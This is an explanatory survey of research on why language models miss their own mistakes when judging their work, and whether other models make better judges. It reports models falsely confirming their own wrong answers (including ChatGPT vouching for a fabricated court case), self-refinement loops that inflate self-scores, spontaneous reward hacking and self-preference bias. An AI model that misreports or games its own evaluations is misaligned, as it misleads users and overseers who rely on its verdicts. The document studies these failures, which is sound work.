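# Why a model that judges its own work reinforces its errors, and whether panels of different models help

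## What is self-evaluation, and why was it expected to work?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can judge answers as well as write them. In self-evaluation, a model checks, scores or ranks its own answers. Developers want this to work because human checking is slow and expensive, and the developer of the strongest model has no stronger one to do the checking. But a model that makes a mistake will often approve it afterwards.

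A New York lawsuit left an unusually good record of a chatbot wrongly confirming its own answer. *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023), written by the federal judge in the case, describes how Steven Schwartz, a lawyer for a passenger suing the airline Avianca, asked ChatGPT for court decisions to support his argument about a time limit. ChatGPT produced several, including "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines". The clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly issued this decision confirmed that it was not authentic. Schwartz had also asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was a real case. It replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. He gave the court two accounts of when he asked. One implied that the reply had reassured him before he filed the papers, the other that he asked later, when he already suspected the case was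 fake. Either way, the second answer was as wrong as the first, and his question had given the model no new information.

One exchange with a 2023 chatbot proves little, but a more systematic test gave a similar result. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open-weight models answer questions about medical images. They then showed each model the image, the question and its own answer in a fresh conversation, and asked whether the answer was correct. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. Medical images are a hard case. On general images, the figure was 22 to 34 percentage points lower across five models, but they still accepted many wrong answers.

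### Three uses of self-evaluation

The harm a wrong verdict does depends on how the verdict is used. It does the least harm when the model is checking an answer before sending it, because a mistake gives only one user a bad answer. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), for example, the model writes a draft, then gets it back with an instruction to review it carefully and write an improved final version. Another method draws several answers from the model and returns one that passes the check.

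Models also mark answers to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions for comparing systems. Many answers are free text that a simple program cannot mark, so researchers use a language model instead. This is commonly called "LLM-as-a-judge", and *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the term whether the model marks another model's work or its own. A bad verdict here distorts the score, and perhaps a decision based on it, but does not change the model.

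When a model evaluates its own work during training, its verdicts change the model itself. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* includes a procedure in which the model scores its own responses from 0 to 5 against a written rubric, then trains on the responses with their scores attached. This is a form of self-rewarding training, in which the model being trained supplies its own verdicts. Training on a wrong verdict affects the model that writes the next answers, and in repeated rounds the same model also judges those answers.

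### Judges and their error rates

A judge is a language model that receives an answer and returns a verdict or a score. Its task depends heavily on whether it also receives the correct answer. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, used a Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, to compare other models' free-text answers with known correct ones. That judge only has to decide whether two phrases mean the same thing. A reference-free judge has no correct answer to compare with and must know it or work it out. Self-evaluation is nearly always reference-free, because a developer who already had the correct answers would have much less need of it.

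Researchers need ground truth to measure how good a judge is, meaning a way to establish correctness that doesn't rely on a model's opinion, such as a known answer or an executable test. They can then sort the judge's verdicts into four groups. The numbers below are invented, but the false acceptance rate is close to the one Jin and colleagues measured.

| 100 answers | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
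|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Wrong | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| Total | 82 | 18 | 100 |

The true-positive rate is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, here 54 of 60, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, here 28 of 40, or 70%. The judge's overall accuracy, 66 right verdicts in 100, doesn't show that it accepts most of the wrong answers.

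Suppose a developer keeps only the 82 accepted answers. Of these, 54 are correct, about 66%, so the filter has raised accuracy from 60% to 66%. With a false-positive rate of 10% and everything else unchanged, the judge would accept 58 answers and 93% of them would be correct. In general, if a share *a* of the answers is correct, the accuracy of the accepted ones is

*a* × TPR / (*a* × TPR + (1 − *a*) × FPR),

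where TPR and FPR are the two rates. This is higher than *a* exactly when the true-positive rate is higher than the false-positive rate. A judge that accepts everything has both rates at 100% and adds nothing, however confident its verdicts sound.

### How a verdict changes a model

There are two common ways to train a model on verdicts. The first uses pairs. The model writes two answers to the same question, a human or automated judge marks one as better, and training makes that answer more likely and the other less likely. The standard method, DPO, comes from *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023). It gives each answer an implicit reward, r = β log(π / π₀), where π is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, π₀ is the probability that a frozen starting copy gives to it, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to that copy.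 The loss for a pair is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Training lowers this loss by raising the chosen answer's reward relative to the rejected one's, and its effect is strongest when the rejected answer currently has the higher reward. Rafailov and colleagues designed DPO for human preferences, but the formula is the same whoever picks the better answer. If a judge prefers a wrong answer to a right one, DPO trains the model towards the wrong one, most strongly when the right one had the higher implicit reward.

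Reinforcement learning scores answers instead of pairing them. In GRPO, the variant behind *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a Chinese model trained to reason at length, the model writes a group of answers to one question and each answer receives a reward. The algorithm then subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a formula that *SAM-R1* (2025) spells out for an image analysis task. Training makes answers above the mean more likely and answers below it less likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model. Suppose a judge accepts three of four answers (reward 1) and rejects one (reward 0). The accepted answers each score about +0.58 and the rejected one scores about −1.73. If the rejected answer was the only correct one, it gets the largest adjustment in the group, and that adjustment makes it less likely.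 If the judge accepts all four, every answer scores 0 and the model learns nothing from the rewards.

Much depends on where the reward comes from. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the developers of DeepSeek-R1 first used rules to reward reasoning, by matching final answers or running code. They added rewards from a model only later, for helpfulness and safety, where no such rule exists.

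### Why checking should be easier than answering

Self-evaluation was expected to work because checking an answer can be easier than finding one. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some searching, but checking 89 × 97 takes one multiplication. Filling in a Sudoku may take many false starts, but checking a completed grid only means looking for repeats in each row, column and box. *Variation in Verification* (2025) calls this "verification asymmetry". If checking is also easier for language models, a model could catch mistakes that it could not avoid making, and could learn from its own verdicts without outside help.

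Song and colleagues made this idea measurable by defining the generation–verification gap. It is the accuracy of a model's answers after filtering or reweighting them by the judge's verdicts, minus their accuracy before. In the table above, the gap is 6 points. They also defined a relative gap, which divides the improvement by the largest improvement possible. Going from 60% to 66% is 6 points out of a possible 40, or about 15%. The relative gap is fairer to strong models, which have few mistakes left to remove, often subtle ones.

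Whether checking an answer is easier than producing it depends on the task. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared nine kinds of question and found that checking helped most on Sudoku, logic puzzles and two sets of school mathematics problems. It helped less on questions about social science, common sense and specialist natural science, because checking those answers takes much the same knowledge as giving them. Matrix multiplication also has no handy shortcut for checking.

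Even when an answer is easier to check than to produce, self-evaluation doesn't help a model that can't do the check. Song and colleagues gave models 288 four-by-four Sudokus. Qwen-2 72B, an Alibaba model with 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), solved 8.8% of them, and filtering its answers by its own verdicts added 17 percentage points. The 7-billion-parameter version gained nothing. The researchers suspected that the models' training text contained plenty of checked mathematics but very little checked Sudoku.

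Results on harder mathematics are somewhat encouraging. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models judged the individual steps of their own solutions to open-ended frontier problems, and human annotators determined which steps were actually correct. Each model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. A judge that accepted every step would only match the share written correctly, so each model must have rejected more bad steps than good ones. It could still have missed many bad steps.

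Recalling a fact is the standard example of a task with no gap. A model has either learned who won an election or it hasn't, and asking it again adds no evidence. On trivia questions, Song and colleagues found gaps below 1 point for every Qwen-2 model, including the largest, which answered 41% correctly.

More recent work by Davidson and colleagues complicates this. They trained eight open models on invented facts and found that the models learned to recognise a fact before they could recall it. They then looked for the same pattern in commercial models, using facts with varying amounts of web coverage. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time when asked for basketball scores from around 2013. When shown a score, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the false ones. For thinly covered facts, then, models are better at recognising the right answer than recalling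 it. This gap disappears once a fact is covered well enough for the model to recall it too, and it doesn't appear when the model has seen almost nothing about the fact, as with old lottery numbers.

This helps self-evaluation less than one might hope, because the researchers supplied the false scores. A model finds its own wrong answer plausible, since it produced it, and so probably has a harder time rejecting it than a false score from someone else. Checking also failed in the same experiments when the researchers retrained the open models on a changed fact. The models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as well.

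Davidson and colleagues distinguish a third kind of gap, in matters of taste. A model may prefer a stronger model's writing to its own without being able to match it. No ground truth exists to show whether that preference is right, so any claim about the gap is hard to test.

### The early evidence

The first large study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), had hopeful results. The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, tested models of 0.8 to 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, word problems, short programs and missing-word prediction. After a model answered a question, they showed it the question again with its proposed answer and two options, (A) True and (B) False. They used the probability that the model gave to (A) as a measure of its confidence and called it P(True). When the 52-billion-parameter model put P(True) above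 one half, the answer was far more likely to be correct than its answers in general. This difference grew with model size, and the researchers concluded that models' ability to check answers was improving faster than their ability to produce them.

The same study also gave reasons for caution. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was near 50% for typical answers and therefore not very informative. Models of every size were better at separating right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models. Kadavath and colleagues noted that models tend to find their own answers more plausible. They also found that showing a model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them improved its judgement, mainly on short questions.

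Two years later Song and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with more models. On mathematics problems, when the judge reasoned before giving a score, the relative gap grew steadily with the computing power spent on pretraining, the first long stage of training on text. The absolute gap showed no such trend, and the smallest models mostly gained nothing or lost. On a scale of 1 to 10, most models gave their own work a 10 more often than any other score. When models trained on their own filtered answers, the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds. The answers also became less varied, possibly because the models failed to recognise correct answers that they rarely gave.

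In 2024 it was reasonable to expect that trend to continue, with larger models becoming steadily better at critiquing their own work. But Lu and colleagues found that recent reasoning models gain almost nothing from separately checking their own answers. The first question is why models fail at checking their own work, even on tasks where checking should be easier than answering. The second is how much a different model adds as a judge, and whether a ninth model adds anything that the second did not.

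## Why does a model miss its own mistakes?

If someone asks a model the same question fifteen times, some mistakes appear once or twice and others appear every time. Mistakes that change from one attempt to the next are slips, such as a dropped minus sign or a misread word. A mistake that keeps recurring is a false belief, only in the sense that training has made a wrong answer the model's usual one.

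Rechecking works well for catching slips, because the model probably won't slip in the same place twice. It does little to catch errors that come from a false belief, because the belief that led the model to the wrong answer also leads it to approve that answer.

Suppose a model writes 100 answers and gets 20 wrong, 12 from false beliefs and 8 from slips. When it checks its own work, it approves 76 of the 80 correct answers, 2 of the 8 slips and all 12 errors from false beliefs. These numbers are invented, as are those for a different judge in the last row.

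| Who checks | Correct answers approved | Slips approved | False beliefs approved | Accuracy of approved answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 80 | 8 | 12 | 80% |
| The model itself | 76 | 2 | 12 | 84% |
| A judge without those beliefs | 76 | 2 | 3 | 94% |

Self-checking raises accuracy from 80% to 84%. But the share of errors that come from false beliefs rises from 60% to 86%, and the model will make those errors again. More checking of the same kind could raise accuracy only to 86%, because even if the model caught every slip, 12 of the 88 approved answers would still be wrong. A judge that passes only 3 of the 12 false beliefs, but is otherwise no better, raises accuracy to 94%.

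The model also overrates its own work, accepting 90 answers when only 80 are correct. Its judge–truth gap, the share of answers a judge accepts minus the share that are correct, is therefore 10 points, compared with 1 point for the other judge.

### Errors that come back every time

Real models make both kinds of error. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, trivia and science questions. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the model's original wrong answer. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. If that pattern holds, stronger models will repeat a larger share of their mistakes.

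The researchers then tested how well four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters could spot each kind of error. One method used P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true. They measured how often P(True) was higher for a random correct answer than for a random wrong one, where guessing gives 50%. The figure was 67% to 85% for inconsistent errors, depending on the model and the questions, and 53% to 75% for self-consistent errors. The check was still somewhat useful on repeated errors, so a model that approves all 12 of its false beliefs is an extreme case. Looking for disagreement among a model's own samples worked less well on these errors, scoring close to or below chance, because a repeated error produces no disagreement.

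A probe, a small network trained to detect errors from a model's activations, outperformed P(True) but was also less accurate on repeated errors. The activations therefore seem to contain less evidence of these mistakes than of others, and better prompting alone may not reveal that evidence.

False beliefs also differ between models. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B repeated an error. This gives some support for using a different model as the judge, as in the table, although the Llama model was five times larger. The support is limited because a judge can accept a wrong answer that it would never have written.

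### Knowing the answer is not enough

If a judge works by comparing an answer with what it knows, it should judge well wherever it can answer well. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 11 models and 21 tasks. Each model answered the questions, then judged answers to the same questions from three other, mostly weaker models. The judges scored much better on questions they had answered correctly, but this may not be because they knew the answers. Those tended to be easy questions that the other models had also answered correctly, and a judge that accepts most answers will do well on those anyway.

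To remove this effect, the researchers recorded three facts about each question as 1 or 0: whether the judge answered it correctly (G), whether the judge's verdict was right (J), and whether the answer under judgement was correct (A). They then calculated the partial correlation between G and J, which measures how closely the two go together once A is held fixed:

(r_GJ − r_GA × r_JA) / √((1 − r_GA²)(1 − r_JA²)),

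where each r is the ordinary correlation between two of the facts. A value near 1 would mean that judging and answering succeed and fail together. Across 11 judges and three representative sets of questions, the value was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 cases and never reached 0.5.

The judges accepted 90% to 97% of correct answers on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions across many subjects, when they had answered the question correctly themselves, but they rejected only 46% to 75% of wrong ones. When they had answered it wrongly, they rejected 30% to 51% of wrong answers. Knowing the right answer helped them catch mistakes, but they still accepted many wrong answers. All 11 judges accepted too many answers, with average judge–truth gaps of 11 to 22 points.

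*Hard2Verify* found the same tendency in Olympiad-level mathematics, where weaker judges marked nearly every step as correct. Its reported scores for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model without reasoning training, imply that the model accepted about 98% of correct steps but caught only about 14% of wrong ones. GPT-5, which reasons at length before judging, caught at least 79% of wrong steps.

Missing knowledge shared by the writer and the judge therefore explains only part of why a model misses its own mistakes. A judge that lacks the relevant knowledge will probably misjudge a wrong answer, but a judge that has it may not use it. Part of the problem is that the judge accepts answers too readily, whoever wrote them, and a different model may do the same.

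Lin and colleagues' result has limited bearing on self-evaluation, because their judges never marked their own answers. When a model does, G and A are identical and the formula divides by zero. Their remedy was to give each judge its own answer as a reference. This raised the partial correlation by about 0.35 on average, and on MMLU-Pro it improved the verdicts of judges that could answer more than half the questions. It should help less in self-evaluation, because when a model checks its own false belief, the reference will usually contain the same mistake.

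### The effect of an answer already given

Even when a model could catch a mistake, seeing its own answer makes it less likely to change that answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for each of 2,000 cities. The model then answered again after receiving advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy. It could see its first answer in half the trials and saw "xx" in its place in the other half. The model changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When the first answer was visible and the advice was blank, the model never changed it.

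When the first answer was hidden, some of the changes in the model's answers came from the randomness of a second attempt. But the model needs that randomness to catch slips on a second look, and showing it the first answer suppresses the randomness.

In further experiments, the effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model, so it depended on whose answer it was. The model wasn't simply copying the answer it saw, because when the researchers swapped its answer to a very easy question for a wrong one, it changed the answer 74.5% of the time. It also didn't resist advice in general. When its answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as probability theory warranted. The effect differs slightly from self-preference, in which a judge favours its own answer more than the answer's quality warrants, because the experiment measured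 changes of mind rather than marks for quality.

An early answer can also lead to new errors, as Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) showed in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections, all chosen to need more reasoning than a model can do before its first word. More than 95% of the time, each model answered yes or no first and then wrote a justification. GPT-4 said that 9,677 was not prime because it equalled 13 × 745, which is 9,685. In a separate session, it correctly said that 13 was not a factor of 9,677. When asked about their false supporting claims in a new session, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own as false and GPT-4 recognised 87%.

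Zhang and colleagues called this snowballing, because a model that starts with a wrong answer generates more false claims that are consistent with it. The recognition rates may slightly overstate the models' ability to spot false claims, since the right response was always no, so a model inclined to say no would have scored well. Asking the models to think step by step greatly reduced wrong answers. But when GPT-4 still went wrong, its reasoning almost always included a false claim that it could reject when asked about it separately. Today's reasoning models seldom open with an unsupported yes or no, but an early wrong step in their reasoning can have a similar effect.

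Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested directly whether it matters whose error it is. Tsui took a question with a wrong answer or a faulty solution and put the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. The model then continued. When a user's message said that 1 + 1 was 3, for example, one model corrected it, but when the same statement was in its own reply, it simply stopped. Tsui defined the "self-correction blind spot" as

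1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's reply / accuracy after the same error in the user's message).

The blind spot is the relative drop in a model's rate of correcting errors when an error appears as its own instead of a user's. If a model reaches the right answer 60% of the time after a user's error and 21% after its own, the blind spot is 65%. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, it averaged 64.5%. This average is not the share of errors that the models failed to correct.

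The test was also artificial. Nobody asked the model to check its reply, so the test measured only spontaneous correction, and most of the errors were planted ones that the model might never have made. Tsui also took errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models then caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have had the knowledge to catch more, but the result suggests that presenting a model's natural mistakes as someone else's helps it catch only a modest share of them. Many of the rest may be false beliefs.

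Models seem to miss planted errors because of their training data. Ordinary fine-tuning examples are polished answers, and most contain no words such as "wait" or "however" to introduce a correction. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without any training. Fine-tuning a Llama model on 5,306 reasoning examples, many of which included corrections, reduced it by 76%.

Checking the work in a new conversation removes the visible history but not the model's false beliefs. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) recommends a new conversation partly because it presents the work as someone else's. Even in new conversations, though, the models in Jin and colleagues' study accepted most of their own wrong answers about medical images.

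### Scores that rise while quality does not

In self-refinement, a model writes something, criticises it and rewrites it, often several times. This can widen the gap between the model's judgement of its work and the work's actual quality, even though the model's parameters never change. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studied such loops with six models, including GPT-4. In one task, the models translated from less common languages and scored their own translations from 0, for no errors, down to −25. The loop kept a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version. This rule keeps real improvements, but it also keeps revisions that the model has overrated, and these accumulate.

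A graduate student scored a sample of the translations from Yoruba. GPT-4 rated its own work too high by an average of 8.1 points at the start and 14.6 after ten rounds, while the human scores had not measurably improved. Gemini's average overrating rose from 9.6 to 17.6 points. In one case, the source sentence was about mice that had been diabetic and no longer were. GPT-4 reversed the meaning and wrote about rats that had developed diabetes, and both it and the human scored the translation −11. Two revisions later, the error remained and the human score was still −11, but GPT-4 gave itself a perfect score of 0.

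GPT-4 fixed the sentence once something else found the errors. Xu and colleagues gave it feedback from a scoring program that had access to a correct translation. The feedback included where the errors were and how serious they were, but not how to correct them. After two revisions, the human score was −1. Without outside feedback, repeated revision did make the writing more fluent, so a reader who couldn't check the original might have thought the translations were improving.

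A model can overrate its own work more even when it doesn't rewrite it. Llama 2 7B overrated its translations by an average of 8.75 points when it scored one per sentence, and by 20.9 points when it chose the best of 32. The more candidates there are, the more likely it is that one of them has a mistake the model doesn't notice.

Pan, He and colleagues (2024) found a second way that scores become inflated in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. GPT-3.5 was both author and judge of 23 college application essays over five rounds of editing, and three people with a background in the humanities scored each version. The judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation kept improving, but the human scores for depth, detail and style levelled off or fell.

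GPT-3.5 could still judge the essays reasonably when a fresh copy saw one at a time, giving scores close to the human ones. The inflation came from the shared conversation. It appeared when author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and became statistically insignificant when they saw different numbers. With GPT-4, the inflation was milder and human scores rose in the later rounds. A fresh judge may therefore prevent this inflation, but it won't necessarily help with the overrated translations. Xu and colleagues' models saw only the latest version or feedback and still overrated their work.

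### How far reasoning models still fail

Reasoning models write out long reasoning before they answer, often with phrases such as "wait" and repeated checks. By Tsui's measure, they largely lack the blind spot. On school mathematics, Llama 3.3 70B had a blind spot of 69%, while a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had one of −3%, meaning it did slightly better when the error was presented as its own. But these errors were planted, and results are less encouraging for the mistakes that reasoning models make themselves.

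In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters on five sets of mathematics problems. They compared each possible answer a model reached with the next one. Over 90% of the time, the further reasoning confirmed the earlier answer. The share of cases in which it corrected a wrong answer was mostly under 2%. Many first answers were already right, so the overall gain in accuracy is more informative. Everything after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the text and added 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy.

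Long reasoning still helps, but mainly before the first answer. Kang and colleagues trained two smaller models on worked solutions with either one candidate answer or six. The six-answer solutions raised final accuracy by about 4 points more than the one-answer solutions, and nearly all of that difference came from better first answers.

*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) looked at the checks that two reasoning models add after an initial answer. DeepSeek-R1 fixed only five failed answers, all by changing the formatting. Alibaba's QwQ fixed none and turned three correct answers into wrong ones. Most of the checks repeated the earlier reasoning.

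Reasoning models correct their own errors far more often before their first complete solution than after it. *FoE* (2026) found genuine corrections in 67.1% of cases before that point and in about 5% afterwards. In 64.2% of the later cases, the model changed the wording but kept the same faulty logic, and in 31.1% it made no correction. The drop could be another effect of having an answer in view. It could also come from the filtering described in the worked example, since any error left in a finished solution is one the model has already missed.

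*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) gives some reason to think that filtering isn't the whole explanation. The study sampled 64 attempts at each question and excluded questions that a model always got right or always got wrong. The model could sometimes answer the remaining questions, yet it often failed to recover from a wrong first step, especially on harder problems. Evidently, a model can persist in an accidental error as well as in a false belief.

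The problem also appears with stronger systems on harder work. *QED* (2026) describes attempts to prove research-level mathematics with the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. When one session both wrote and checked a proof, it tended to accept its own flawed arguments. When a separate call to the same model checked the proof without the earlier reasoning, it still often missed subtle flaws. These observations come from building a system, not from a controlled comparison, but they agree with the experiments on smaller models.

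Training can repair much of this when the signal comes from a better judge. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found that their proof-writing model tended to call its proofs correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore had the model write an assessment after each proof and rewarded both. For output in the right format, the reward was

0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m,

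where s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the model's own score, and m measures whether the problems it reports are real and justify its score. All three run from 0 to 1. If a worthless proof comes with a claim of perfection, the reward is 0. If the model admits that the proof is worthless and describes the flaws accurately, it earns 0.24. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns 1.

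After this training, the proofs that the model rated highest among 32 attempts were clearly better than its average proof, according to the verifier. On competition problems that it couldn't fully solve, it usually identified the real flaws in its attempts. The verifier had first learned from proofs scored by mathematicians, so human judgment also shaped how the model learned to assess its work.

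## Do models favour their own answers because they wrote them?

When researchers ask a model to choose between its own answer and another model's, it often chooses its own. The reason can't be determined from how often this happens, because several explanations could produce the same rate. The model's own answers may be better. It may be unable to tell which answer is right, perhaps because it can't solve the question itself, so it guesses or relies on the same false belief that produced its own wrong answer. Or it may favour its own text because it recognises the text or finds it familiar.

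The two problems need different remedies, however. Hiding who wrote an answer might reduce favouritism, but it won't help a judge that doesn't know the right answer.

### Recognition and familiarity

Early research assumed the effect was favouritism and looked for its cause. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested whether models prefer their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarised news articles. The researchers then showed each model its own summary next to one by another model or a person and asked, in separate prompts, which was better and which the model had written. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time without training for the task.

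The researchers then used 500 articles to train GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, and accuracy rose above 90%. The better a model became at recognising its summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, followed the same trend. In another test, the researchers labelled each summary with its source. When they swapped the labels, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred the summary falsely labelled as theirs, but only on one of the two sets of articles.

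Panickssery and colleagues acknowledged that a correlation didn't prove recognition caused the preference. They also had no independent measure of which summaries were better, so they couldn't show the preference was undeserved. Many of the choices also depended on the order of the two summaries. Reversing it changed GPT-4's choice 25% of the time and Llama 2's 89% of the time.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared models' judgments with people's, using 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. When people preferred GPT-4's answer to another model's, GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time. When they preferred the other model's answer, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. This gap of 52 percentage points was the largest among eight judges, three of which underrated their own answers. But people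 preferred the other answer in only 278 of GPT-4's 2,238 comparisons, and many of those may have been close calls. In one of the 278, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 began by explaining that it couldn't see physical objects, while GPT-3.5 just gave the list. People preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer.

Wataoka and colleagues suggested that judges favour familiar text, which they measured by perplexity. A model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given the text before it. For a text of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, perplexity is

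exp(−(log p₁ + … + log p_N) / N).

If every token had a probability of one quarter, the perplexity would be 4. Lower values mean the text is more predictable to the model, and a model's own text usually has low perplexity. The researchers couldn't get these probabilities from GPT-4, so they tested six older open models. Four favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, and they did so about equally whether or not they had written the answer. A judge could therefore prefer its own text without recognising it.

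A model assigns a high probability to its usual wrong answers as well as to its usual style. A judge that favours low-perplexity text may therefore be responding to familiar phrasing, or to a claim that fits its false beliefs.

### Allowing for better answers

Checking whether a judge's preference for its own answers is deserved requires a separate measure of quality. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the combined verdict of three other models, which they called the gold judgment. They took the win rate a model gave its own answers and subtracted the win rate those answers received under the gold judgment. The gold judgment is only an approximate measure, since it agreed with human annotators on 74% of a sample of 100 comparisons.

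One of their comparisons shows why this correction is necessary. Qwen2.5 72B underrated its own answers relative to those of Llama 3.1 70B, preferring them in 52.3% of cases, while the gold judges preferred them in 54.5%. Without the gold judges, Qwen would have seemed to favour itself slightly, because Llama preferred Qwen's answers in 50.0% of cases.

Comparing a model's verdicts with gold judgments doesn't separate a preference for its own answers from an inability to tell good answers from bad ones. Chen and colleagues measured a bias of 41.7 percentage points in the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, and 2.1 points in the 14-billion-parameter version, and concluded that larger models were less biased. But a judge that chose at random would pick its own answers half the time. If those answers deserved to win only 8% of the time, it would show a bias of 42 points without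 favouring them.

### Replacing the judge's mistake with another model's

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated favouritism from poor judgment. They began by splitting the measured bias into two parts. Let accuracy be the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer really is the better one. Unearned credit is the average probability that the judge gives to its own answer when that answer is worse. Unrecognised merit is the average probability that it gives to the other answer when its own is better. Then

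bias = (1 − accuracy) × unearned credit − accuracy × unrecognised merit.

Suppose a judge with an accuracy of 0.6 gives its own wrong answers an average probability of 0.40 and its own right answers 0.85. Its unearned credit is 0.40 and its unrecognised merit is 1 − 0.85 = 0.15, so its bias is 0.4 × 0.40 − 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.16 − 0.09 = 0.07. The bias is small because two larger errors partly cancel out, so Roytburg and colleagues concentrated on the unearned credit.

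They then replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and kept the competing answer. The question is just as hard for the judge, but it wrote neither answer. If the judge in the example gives the other model's wrong answer a probability of 0.35, only 0.05 of the 0.40 it gave its own wrong answer is due to authorship. Of the 0.16 that unearned credit adds to its bias, 0.02 comes from favouritism and 0.14 from poor judgment.

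Roytburg and colleagues applied this test to reproductions of four earlier studies, including those by Panickssery and colleagues and Chen and colleagues. The judges were mostly open models with up to 72 billion parameters. For open-ended tasks, which had no answer key, other models decided which answer was worse. On average, 89.6% of the apparent self-preference also appeared when the judges assessed other models' inferior answers, leaving 10.4% that might be due to authorship. This remainder was statistically significant in 28 of 54 combinations of judge and task. The abstract can be read as reversing the two percentages, but the results and conclusion are clear.

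The average hides large differences, as these examples show. AlpacaEval is a set of open-ended requests, MATH500 is a set of competition maths problems, and CNN/DailyMail is one of the news datasets that Panickssery and colleagues used.

| Judge | Task | Support for own inferior answers | Support for others' inferior answers | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | AlpacaEval | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
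| Qwen2.5 32B | AlpacaEval | 22.3% | 10.4% | +11.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH500 | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | MATH500 | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
| GPT-4 | CNN/DailyMail summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

The smallest Qwen model, which had shown the 41.7-point bias in Chen and colleagues' study, made judgments that were close to random. On AlpacaEval, the excess support for its own inferior answers was 9.2 points for the 14-billion-parameter version and 11.9 for the 32-billion version. After accounting for poor judgment, the larger Qwen models were therefore more biased, the opposite of the earlier conclusion.

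The GPT-4 result needs more caution because the replacement summaries came from newer models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. They lost the same comparisons as GPT-4's summaries, but may have lost by less. In general, the method matches answers only by whether they lost, not by how bad they were or what was wrong with them. Some results also rest on few examples, such as Qwen2.5 72B's figure on MATH500, which is based on 20 wrong answers.

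In one check of whether the match was close enough, the researchers used only replacements that reached the same wrong final answer as the judge. Qwen2.5 72B still favoured its own version by about 8 points, averaged over mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. The final answer can't explain that difference, because it was the same in both versions, but familiar reasoning or wording might.

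Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested newer models on pairs of answers of about equal quality. To find these pairs, they had two strong models score the answers that 20 models gave to 100 AlpacaEval requests, and kept pairs whose average scores differed by no more than 0.25 on a 10-point scale. They counted how often each judge chose its own answer, whichever came first, then subtracted how often it chose a given answer when other models had written both.

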